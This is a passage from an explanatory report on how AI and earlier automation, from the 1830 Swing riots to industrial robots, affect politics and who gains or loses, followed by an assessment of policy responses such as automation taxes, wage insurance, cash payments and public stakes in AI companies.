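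With this method, one more recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. But the records miss most machines, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes and only 36 of these had advertisements mentioning one. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. The method also can't fully separate the effect of the machines from that of the poor harvest before the riots, which may have hurt wheat-growing districts most.

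Access to other jobs seems to have reduced rioting in some places. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, perhaps because workers could leave for the towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land on which laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons rely on simple correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the soil results.

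Caprettini and Voth note that the riots ushered in a period of political reform, including the 1832 act that gave more men the vote. The abstract of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that, for decades, farms in riot areas adopted less new technology and inventors there patented less, but the published article doesn't repeat this claim.

Caprettini and Voth argue that later technologies caused less unrest because they spread more gradually, affected fewer workers and often created new skilled jobs. AI could spread as quickly as the threshing machine did. However, many office workers live in cities with plenty of other employers, though AI may affect those jobs too. Workers could also easily find and burn a threshing machine, whereas a graduate who can't find work may never learn whether AI was the reason, and the computers that run it may be far away.

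### Robots and votes

Most of the rioters of 1830 couldn't vote, and the government had little reason to slow the spread of machines on their behalf. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites figures showing that British output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 14 percent. People also worked 20 percent longer, so their hourly pay probably fell. Wages then more than doubled by 1900, but many of the workers who had first lost out had died by that time. Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote.

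Their own study concerns Americans who could vote. They measured how much each local area's exposure to industrial robots rose between 2011 and 2015 by weighting the national growth of robots in each industry by that industry's share of local workers. For example, if a tenth of an area's workers make cars and American carmakers add eight robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure rises by 0.8, which is close to the average. They then compared this rise with the change in the Republican share of the vote between 2012 and 2016.

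Donald Trump gained more votes in areas with more new robots, but the estimated size of the effect depends on the method. The table compares a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots with one at the 25th.

| Method | Additional Republican gain in the more exposed county |
|---|---|
| No controls | 1.3 points |
| Comparing counties within a state, with controls for education, trade and other factors | 0.4 points |
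| The same, using each area's industries in 1980 to predict its exposure | 0.9 points |

The last method is meant to rule out recent local events that affected both robots and votes. Frey and colleagues used it to calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure had grown 95 percent less. The final column of the next table repeats their calculation with the estimate from the second method.

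| | Actual result | Their estimate | With the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Trump by 0.2 points | Clinton by 3.8 | Clinton by 1.4 |
| Wisconsin | Trump by 0.8 | Clinton by 0.3 | Trump by 0.3 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump by 0.7 | Clinton by 0.01 | Trump by 0.4 |
| Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton | 306–232 | 260–278 | 290–248 |

The claim that robots decided the election is therefore fragile. Even on the paper's own estimate, it depends on Pennsylvania changing hands by a hundredth of a percentage point. The estimate became too imprecise to be useful when it was based on exposure predicted from European robot use and included all the controls. In an election this close, almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the result. It is more plausible that robots moved some votes toward Trump, but county data can't show whether the people who switched were those who had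 lost work.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used surveys of individual voters in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated how likely each person would have been to hold each job before robots spread, given the person's characteristics and region. They didn't use current jobs because someone who lost a factory job to a robot might now be a waiter. They then combined these probabilities with how easily machines could do each job and how fast the country was adopting robots.

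Suppose a man with little schooling would have had a 40 percent chance of factory work that scores 0.9 for automatability and a 60 percent chance of other work that scores 0.2. His average score is 0.48. A graduate in the same town with a 5 percent chance of factory work scores 0.235. The gap in their exposure is wider when the country installs robots faster.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. This is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. It can't be read as the share of support caused by robots, because even the less exposed people lived in an economy with robots. The researchers also didn't observe whether any particular voter had lost anything to a machine. Stanig,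 one of the researchers, warned in an interview (Dolan, 2022, *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) against concluding from the results that economic distress is the only or main cause of the radical right's success.

PRI (2022) reports that exposure also pushed some voters toward the radical left, but that this effect was only a third as strong. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why the right gained more. Robots may have contributed to that decline. In a study of 15 European countries, Anelli and his co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, because jobs moved from unionized industries to less unionized ones. Workers who might have bargained together over the machines were left to protest individually by voting.

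Elections exist partly so that angry people can remove a government peacefully, so voting for an outsider isn't a breakdown of democracy. Neither study measures whether leaders later broke the rules. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier version of the European study, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), which found that people exposed to automation were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

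### When the losers have degrees

Industrial robots mostly hurt factory workers without degrees, but many of the people whose work AI can do are university graduates. The weak hiring since 2022 has affected the young most. Graduates tend to have more political resources than a farm laborer had in 1830. They know how to organize a campaign or bring a lawsuit, and some have professional bodies to represent them. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Their success suggests that educated workers threatened by AI may get protection from existing institutions before they lose faith in them, although most office workers have no comparable union.

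Graduates who feel threatened may still turn to the populist right. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, analyzed a survey of working-age people in 27 countries from late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought that a robot, a program or AI was likely to replace them within five years. Graduates who felt replaceable had about 22 percent higher odds of supporting a populist right-wing party than graduates who did not. For example, if 12 percent of graduates who felt secure supported such a party, about 14 percent of those who felt replaceable would. People without degrees showed no such difference.

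A difference of two percentage points is enough to matter in a close election, but far too small to show a broad revolt among graduates. Each person answered the survey only once, so general pessimism about society could explain both the fear of replacement and the vote. Graduates who felt replaceable didn't differ significantly from other graduates in their support for green, conservative or liberal parties.

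*What is Work For?* (2026) reports that in British data from after ChatGPT's release, people who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged". Some of them also wanted more redistribution, which is normally a demand of the left. But in the study's four-country sample, people who reported greater AI exposure in their own jobs had more favorable views of AI's effect on society. Political discontent may therefore depend less on how much of a job AI can do than on whether the worker expects to be worse off because of it.

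The historian and scientist Peter Turchin gives a reason to worry about disappointed graduates in particular. In *End Times* (2023), he argues that societies become unstable when they produce more people who expect elite positions than there are positions to fill. Some of those who miss out become what he calls counter-elites, who turn against the system and lead a public that has its own grievances. Turchin thinks poor people seldom bring down a government without leaders, and that lawyers who can't find careers can become those leaders.

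His mathematical version of the theory multiplies three kinds of pressure:

political stress = mass discontent × competition among elites × financial weakness of the state

Mass discontent rises when wages fall relative to output per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Competition among elites rises when more people seek each elite position. The state is weaker when it has more debt and when people distrust it more.

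AI could raise both mass discontent and competition for good positions. If wages fell by 10 percent relative to output per head, mass discontent would rise by 11 percent (1 / 0.9). If there were also 50 percent more aspirants for each good position, stress would rise by 67 percent. But AI could also strengthen the state. If faster growth also halved the burden of public debt, and nothing else changed, stress would end up 17 percent below where it started. If the debt burden fell by only a fifth, stress would still rise by a third. In this theory, AI's effect on a country's stability therefore depends partly on how much of the gains its government collects.

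Turchin became well known partly because he predicted in 2010 that unrest in the United States would peak around 2020, a year of mass protests and a disputed election. Skeptical historians object that one successful forecast is a weak test, especially when a pandemic contributed to the unrest. They also doubt that anyone can measure "elites" the same way in ancient Rome and modern America. And with so many factors to choose from, it is easy to find some that rose before a past crisis.

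In Spain and Greece after the financial crisis, a large surplus of educated young people transformed politics, but democratic rules survived. In 2013, more than half of the young people in each country's labor force were unemployed, many of them graduates. Huge protests had broken out in 2011, while unemployment was still rising, and outsider parties later broke up the old party systems. Syriza, a radical left party that had won less than 5 percent of the Greek vote in 2009, came to power in 2015 and left office after losing the 2019 election.

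### What people fear and do in 2026

Far more people worry about losing work to AI than say it has happened to them. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 U.S. adults, 53 percent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37 percent didn't, according to Konduparty, a reporter for The American Bazaar. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports that 61 percent of Democrats were worried, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Graduates lean toward the Democrats, but education can't explain much of this gap because worry was broadly similar across education levels.

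In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon surveyed 1,250 employed Americans through YouGov. He reports in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, an article first published by The Conversation, that about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

The sample included no unemployed people, who are the most likely to have lost a job to AI. The official unemployment rate was 4.1 percent that July. Even if half of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, the total share of the labor force that had done so would still be under 5 percent. Its questions about lost jobs also missed beginners who were never hired, an omission that may matter more because most of the early damage appears to be in hiring. Workers may also be wrong about why they lost a job or won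 a promotion.

Among people who use AI at work, those who gain most from it seem to worry least. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the most worried workers had handed some tasks to AI but thought it had barely raised their productivity. Workers who saw the largest gains were more optimistic, and 14 percent of them said they had become more likely to ask for a raise. But they made up only 6 percent of the sample, too few to provide much political support for AI.

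Open resistance at work is hard to measure. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, reported in 2025 that nearly a third of the employees it surveyed admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI plans. But Writer counted refusing to use AI tools as sabotage, and ignoring a chatbot because it makes mistakes is very different from a laborer burning a threshing machine. Writer also has a commercial reason to present reluctance as a problem that companies must solve. The figure is better evidence that many employees dislike how their companies introduce AI than that they are trying to stop it.

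Politicians have been slow to take up these fears. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Attention to AI's effects on work grew, but even in 2026 fewer than 1 percent of speeches mentioned them. When politicians proposed a response, 55 percent of the mentions concerned investment or helping firms to adopt AI, 22 percent concerned regulation or restrictions, and 21 percent concerned training. Only 2 percent concerned compensation for workers who lose out. The parties divide roughly as follows:

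| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats | Mostly an opportunity | Promote adoption |
| Radical right | Similar to the mainstream right | Promote adoption |
| Social democrats | Opportunity and threat about equally | Lean toward adoption |
| Greens | More a threat than an opportunity | Evenly split between adoption and regulation |
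| Radical left | A threat | Regulate and restrict |

Robots helped the radical right win votes. Surprisingly, it apparently attracts people who have lost out to machines without opposing the machines. Frey and colleagues note that Trump also barely mentioned technology in 2016 and instead promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs. A party can gain from anger about the economy while blaming immigrants or foreign competitors. If it wins, its government may speed up the automation that hurt its voters, which could deepen their distrust.

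Parties may also hesitate because AI is a poor issue for mobilizing voters. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who hadn't read a political statement, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Other participants read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced.

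The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements reduced polarization, because optimists reacted more to the pessimistic message and pessimists more to the optimistic one. On most divisive issues, by contrast, politicians can expect their message to motivate the people who already agree with them.

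About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one on the website. More than half of those chose the balanced petition, which called for both promoting AI and protecting workers. A single invented statement can't show how people would react to years of campaigning or to layoffs among their friends, and the survey took place before AI agents were in wide use. Still, the survey helps explain why widespread pessimism hasn't yet produced a mass movement.

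### If governments no longer need workers

Another danger is that rulers stop responding to pressure from rioters and voters. Governments now depend on workers for most of their tax revenue, either directly or through what workers spend, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep them healthy and educated.

Suppose schools and clinics cost $100 billion a year and raise workers' output by $400 billion. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $120 billion, a profit of $20 billion. If AI does most of the work, the same spending might raise workers' output by only $100 billion, and the government would get back $30 billion, a loss of $70 billion. A ruler who cares only about revenue would then close the schools, though a government that cares about its citizens, or needs their votes, may still pay for them.

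Countries that depend on oil or minerals have faced a version of this problem, which economists call the resource curse. Autor and Kausik warn that a falling labor share could bring similar risks if workers don't own much of the capital. They write that monarchs or oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, which typically have low labor shares, unequal wealth and poor records on democratic freedom.

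Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), arguing that once AI produces most of the revenue of companies and states, the powerful will have less reason to invest in ordinary people. This could happen without anyone being malicious, because a company that keeps paying staff it doesn't need loses business to one that lets them go, and a state that spends heavily on unproductive citizens may fall behind its rivals.

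*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond money. States also need people as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. In 1830, the British government needed soldiers willing to face the rioters. If AI can watch the population, run the offices and operate the weapons, a government can survive without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people who lose influence in one area to lose it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that make it even easier to do without workers.

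Autor and Kausik's counterexample is Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than 50 years before it found oil under the North Sea, so its voters could insist on a share of the money from the start. Botswana is a stronger counterexample. It was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, and prospectors discovered large diamond deposits soon afterward. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 voters peacefully removed the party that had governed since independence.

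Political scientists disagree about how common the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century on, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) replied that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of profits that had gone to foreign companies. If this is right, the danger depends on who receives the money as well as how much there is. AI profits currently go to private companies, so today's democracies may be at greater risk of owners gaining power over the government than of the government becoming independent of its citizens.

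A low labor share doesn't by itself end democracy. In Ireland, workers receive well under half of gross domestic product, largely because multinational companies record big profits there, yet the country remains a stable democracy. But this is a weak test of Drago and Laine's argument, because the Irish state still needs Irish teachers, nurses and police officers, and the multinationals still need Irish staff. Even oil states need many people to run their ports and hospitals, though some hire foreigners who can't vote. No government has yet been able to do without nearly all human work, so full automation may be more dangerous than past cases suggest.

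Voters are therefore in a stronger position to demand a legal claim on the income from AI while employers and governments still need people, because a general strike can bring a country to a halt. If they wait until machines can do nearly everything, they will still have their votes, but a strike will cause little disruption.

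## Which policies would change who gains and who loses?

Governments can influence which tasks firms automate, help people find and keep work, redistribute the income from AI, or give more people a share in the companies that earn it. Discouraging automation reduces the losses that governments need to compensate, but it can block technology that would have made the country richer.

### Taxing automation

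Tax law already affects what firms automate. Suppose a clerk would do a job for $20 an hour after tax. With a 30 percent tax on labor, the employer must pay $28.57. If a program does the work for $26, the employer saves $2.57 by replacing her, but the government loses $8.57 in tax. If the clerk finds no other work, the country is $6 worse off for each hour of work.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The tax on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, then to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. They calculate that the best rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Switching from the 2010s system to these rates would raise employment by 4 percent and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points.

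If Congress can't agree on such a reform, Acemoglu and colleagues favor a separate automation tax of about 10 percent on capital that takes over tasks from people. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10 percent. They estimate that the tax would raise employment by 1.1 percent and the labor share by 1.9 percentage points. It would cost the economy little, because it would stop only automation that barely saves money.

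For the same reason, it would do little to slow AI that costs a fraction of a person's wage. It might save a call-center job that a machine does 5 percent more cheaply, but not the job of a translator whom AI undercuts by 90 percent. A tax high enough to save the translator would deprive customers of most of the gain.

Korinek and Lockwood argue in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that taxes on robots and computing hardware discourage investment and slow productivity growth. Watson makes a similar argument in a Tax Foundation paper, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. The objection is strong against a tax on all capital, because workers with fewer machines produce less. It is weaker against a tax on automation alone, which Acemoglu and colleagues would ideally combine with a small cut in other capital taxes. But a tax inspector would struggle to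 tell whether an AI assistant replaces a bookkeeper or helps her. South Korea's policy, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the first "robot tax", avoided much of this difficulty by working through a tax credit for investment in automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that even business owners could gain from an automation tax, because laid-off workers buy less. Suppose AI can do a worker's $100 of labor for $30, and the replaced worker then spends $35 less on the industry's products. If ten equal firms share the lost sales, the firm that automates loses only $3.50. It would therefore pay up to $66.50 to install the AI, although the firms as a group would gain only if installation cost less than $35.

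The example assumes that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their old income. If they recovered 80 percent, the industry would lose $10 in sales instead of $35, so good unemployment benefits would reduce the problem. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. The distortion remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, but a central bank that keeps total spending up could offset much of the damage.

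An automation tax may be worthwhile only for a time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that the best tax on robots drops to zero once the workers who can't change occupation have retired. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

### Helping more people use AI

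Governments can also subsidize AI training for people with less skill or schooling, who gained most in the majority of trials. Employers strongly influence who uses AI. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish surveys, 83 percent of workers used chatbots if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47 percent of other workers, and encouragement also narrowed the gap in use between men and women. Lower adoption costs could also narrow pay gaps, as they do in Althoff and Reichardt's forecast.

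Taxpayers would pay for the training, and some experts would lose income as more people became able to do their work. Training alone won't help where the law reserves a task for license holders, so governments may also have to let nurses or paralegals do more. The benefit ends if AI can do the whole task alone. Training also has to teach people when to ignore AI, since the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs did worse with an AI adviser.

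### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining has a mixed record. In a large trial of US federal programs, the research company Mathematica found no evidence that offering people money for training, on top of job counseling, raised their earnings within 30 months. Programs that train people for specific jobs in growing industries have done better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues report earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent from such programs. But these programs screened their applicants and served mostly low-wage workers, so they may not work as well for a 50-year-old bookkeeper.

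The closest comparison may be Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. Applicants who got into the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

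The program also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. If their new job paid less than their old one, the government covered half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. The insurance seems to have paid for itself, because people who find work sooner pay more tax and claim fewer benefits. A Canadian trial in the 1990s found much smaller effects.

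Wage insurance covers only a small part of a large loss. The 50-year-old bookkeeper who stood to lose $150,000 by age 65 would get $10,000 back. Wage insurance also does nothing for graduates who can't find a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. That is a serious gap, since most of AI's early damage seems to be in hiring. A subsidy for employers who hire beginners would help these graduates more directly, though it would also pay for some hiring that would have happened anyway.

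### Public jobs or cash?

Retraining can't help much if there are too few jobs to train for. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should then create jobs instead of sending everyone money. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects to a universal basic income (UBI), which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work, and to similar plans for AI dividends. He thinks they undervalue the purpose and social contact that people get from work, and that they would use up money that could pay for new jobs in care and education.

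His other main argument is that plentiful jobs give workers bargaining power. They can refuse a bad offer, so employers have to pay more. An experiment in India by Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues supports this. After a reform made a public job guarantee work better, poor households' earnings rose by about 14 percent, and most of the gain came from private employers.

Sperling also points to the public works programs of the 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks would be cheaper, but he chose to create jobs. Sperling cites research showing that men who joined one of these programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. However, public jobs often don't lead to private ones. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programs and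 found that public employment had little or even a negative effect on people's later chances of work.

Trials of cash payments have generally not found that people stop working:

| Trial | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1,000 low-income adults | $1,000 a month for three years | 2 percentage points fewer in the labor force; 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
| Finland, 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in a year |
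| Kenya, thousands of adults in poor villages | About $0.75 a day, for up to 12 years | No overall reduction in the first two years; some moved from wage work to self-employment |

In the American trial, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year relative to a comparison group that got $50 a month. Recipients were still much better off, but Eva Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality. The Finnish result is hard to interpret because the government changed the rules for other unemployed people during the trial.

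These trials gave people extra money in an economy that still has jobs, so they can't show how people would live if the payments permanently replaced their wages, or how the taxes to fund them would affect everyone else. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

If only certain groups lose, spending on jobs can help them much more than spending the same amount on equal payments to everyone. A budget of $350 billion a year would give every American about $1,000, or pay for five million jobs at $70,000 each. But public jobs don't suit people who are too ill to work, and creating useful ones takes time. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) concentrates on financial support because it is easier to provide, while keeping full employment as a goal. AI companies might prefer this approach because it leaves them free to automate,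 but it can still be right, since an unemployed worker may need money before anyone can create a suitable job.

### What to tax when wages shrink

Both cash and public jobs need tax revenue, and about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how much a tax on labor can raise as wages shrink. In their model, the rate that raises the most is

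1 / (1 + ε × labor share)

where ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and the labor share is 60 percent, the rate is 77 percent and it raises 46 percent of national output. If the labor share drops to 20 percent, even a rate of 91 percent raises only 18 percent. No government would want to tax wages that heavily, but the calculation shows that higher rates can't make up for a vanishing tax base.

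Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead. A constant 25 percent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and on the wealth people already own. Under this tax, someone with $100,000 in savings can buy $80,000 worth of goods. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. But it reduces what retired people with modest savings can buy. It also takes a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's, unless the government returns the revenue as equal payments or taxes heavy spenders at higher rates.

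The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI services. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's chatbot subscription but not the AI an insurer uses to process claims, because a tax on business use discourages efficient production. They would also tax rents, such as monopoly profits and the value of land, because taxing them doesn't discourage useful investment. But tax offices find it hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, which had no influence over the analysis.

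Many politicians and executives have proposed simpler taxes on AI use. According to Wossnig, the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow has proposed taxing AI use by the token, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a levy of 3 percent on revenue from AI models. At their revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would pay about $3.2 billion a year under such a levy. That is less than $10 per American, but enough to pay about 650,000 displaced workers $5,000 a year. Critics such as the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey warn that an AI tax would push customers toward foreign models. A government can reduce this problem by charging the tax where the customer is, as many countries do with sales taxes on digital services.

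A consumption tax fails if AI systems eventually own companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn, because people then consume little of the output. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. The rate depends on how much people prefer benefits now to larger benefits later. It is about 4 percent a year in their simplest model and about 11 percent in another version with very productive AI.

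### Taxes that leave no group worse off

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, calculate which taxes would make AI a Pareto improvement for workers, meaning that some gain and none lose. In their model, AI can replace some workers, such as data clerks. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI but could also work elsewhere. The remaining workers, such as doctors and teachers, see their pay rise in line with total output, so the main problem is how to share the gains between the workers AI can replace and those who build it.

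Clerks can't earn more than AI costs for the same work. If one hour of a builder's time produces AI that does four hours of clerical work, builders earn four times as much as clerks. That ratio holds however many clerks or builders there are. Retraining clerks as builders therefore doesn't narrow the pay gap, although each clerk who retrains gets the higher wage.

The table applies the model's formulas to two groups of equal size, with only builders producing AI. Output and pay all start at 100.

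| Clerical hours replaced per builder's hour | Output | Clerks' pay | Builders' pay | Tax on builders that keeps clerks at 100 | Tax on builders that makes pay equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 106 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 167 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

To keep clerks at their old income, the tax rate on builders must first rise and then fall. Clerks' losses grow quickly at first, but later builders earn so much that a smaller share of their pay is enough to cover those losses. To share the gains equally, the rate must keep rising. Builders still gain in both cases. When AI replaces four hours, for example, they keep 150 after compensating clerks and 125 if everyone earns the same.

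If one company controls AI, it charges more and produces less. This slows the fall in clerks' pay but also leaves less to share:

| | Four hours: competition | Four hours: monopoly | Nine hours: competition | Nine hours: monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 125 | 119 | 167 | 149 |
| Clerks' pay | 50 | 69 | 33 | 54 |
| Builders' pay | 200 | 144 | 300 | 186 |
| Monopoly profit per clerk | 0 | 24 | 0 | 59 |
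| Payment needed to bring a clerk back to 100 | 50 | 31 | 67 | 46 |

By the time AI replaces nine hours, a tax on the monopolist's profit is enough to cover the clerks' losses. When it replaces only four, even taking the whole profit would not cover them, so the government also has to tax builders. After compensating the clerks, builders keep 114 without a profit tax, about 125 if the government takes half of the profit, and 150 if it restores competition.

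Jackson and Kanik find that a cap on the price of AI or a 100 percent tax on its profit would restore competitive output. The tax works only because they assume that a company that keeps no profit, however much it produces, will choose to produce the competitive amount. But a company might never develop the AI if it expected the tax to take all its profit or the price cap to be too low.

The taxes in their model also do no harm to the economy because everyone works a fixed number of hours and nobody can leave the country. The model has no investors, so the gains from competitive AI go to engineers. In the real AI industry, the largest known profits are in chips. Jackson and Kanik note that owners of computing hardware, energy and land could receive the gains instead, in which case the tax should fall on those owners.

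### Giving the public a share

A government that owns shares in AI companies doesn't need to tax their profits as heavily. Norway and Alaska have done something similar with oil, but they use the money differently. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and also owns part of the oil fields. It saves the proceeds in a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 per resident. The fund invests outside Norway, and the government aims to spend about 3 percent of it each year on public services and other budget items.

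Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a fund, which is now worth about $80 billion. Nearly every resident receives a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Residents can see what they get from the fund, but the dividend competes with schools and other services for money, and since 2016 politicians have repeatedly paid less than the original formula would have provided. Norway's system can give more to people in need, but only if voters trust parliament to spend the money well.

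Norway could tax oil heavily because the oil can't leave the country, but AI companies can move some of their work elsewhere. A country without AI companies can still buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's fund does. If it pays the market price, it gets only a normal return unless AI proves more profitable than investors expected. The shares work as insurance because they gain most if AI transforms the economy.

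Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take shares in AI companies without paying for them. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to give half of their equity to a public fund, which would also have voting rights and board seats, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent of that in the first year, or about $1,000 per person, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). The plan would also fund housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

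Existing shareholders, including pension savers and foreigners, would pay. For a single worker whose pay has fallen by $8,000 a year, the dividend would replace an eighth of the loss. Paying 5 percent in cash from companies such as OpenAI, which still lose money, would be hard unless the fund sold shares. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Even if the courts allowed it, investors who feared another transfer might demand higher returns before financing new companies.

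Politicians on both the left and the right have shown interest in public stakes in AI companies. President Donald Trump has raised the idea, as PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026) reports, but by July he had released no details of his talks with the industry. A government could instead ask for shares in return for land, electricity or loans, which would be fairer to investors. A state that profits from an AI company may also be reluctant to regulate it or to help its competitors, and control over the company could strengthen a ruler who no longer needs taxpayers.

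Korinek and Lockwood also discuss universal basic capital, which would give shares to individuals, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share exceptional profits. Shares owned by individuals would be harder for a government to misuse, but people in financial trouble might sell them early. A windfall clause costs taxpayers nothing, but it is voluntary, so companies that refuse to sign would attract investors more easily.

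### A short transition or a permanent change?

The best choice depends on whether displaced workers will eventually find jobs that pay about as well as their old ones.

| Policy | If the transition is short | If the labor share falls for good |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow automation tax | Can protect workers who are close to retirement | Blocks larger and larger gains as AI gets cheaper |
| Training and wage insurance | Work well if other employers are hiring | Help only while there are jobs to move into |
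| Public jobs | Keep people in work until hiring recovers | Can continue, but need revenue from something other than wages |
| Equal cash payments | Give most of the money to people who have lost nothing | Become more useful as more people lose their wages |
| Taxes on consumption and rents | Less urgent, because wages still provide revenue | Become the main source of revenue |
| Public ownership of shares | Builds up too slowly to help | Provides income that grows with the owners' share |

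Governments don't know which case they face, but they can't wait to find out before starting a fund, because it would take decades to grow. Suppose a country invests 1 percent of its national income every year, and the investments grow three percentage points faster than the economy. After 20 years the fund is worth about 27 percent of a year's income. Paying out 4 percent of it each year would provide about 1 percent of national income, about a tenth of what workers would lose if the labor share fell by ten points. Wage insurance, by contrast, can start paying as soon as a displaced worker takes a new job.
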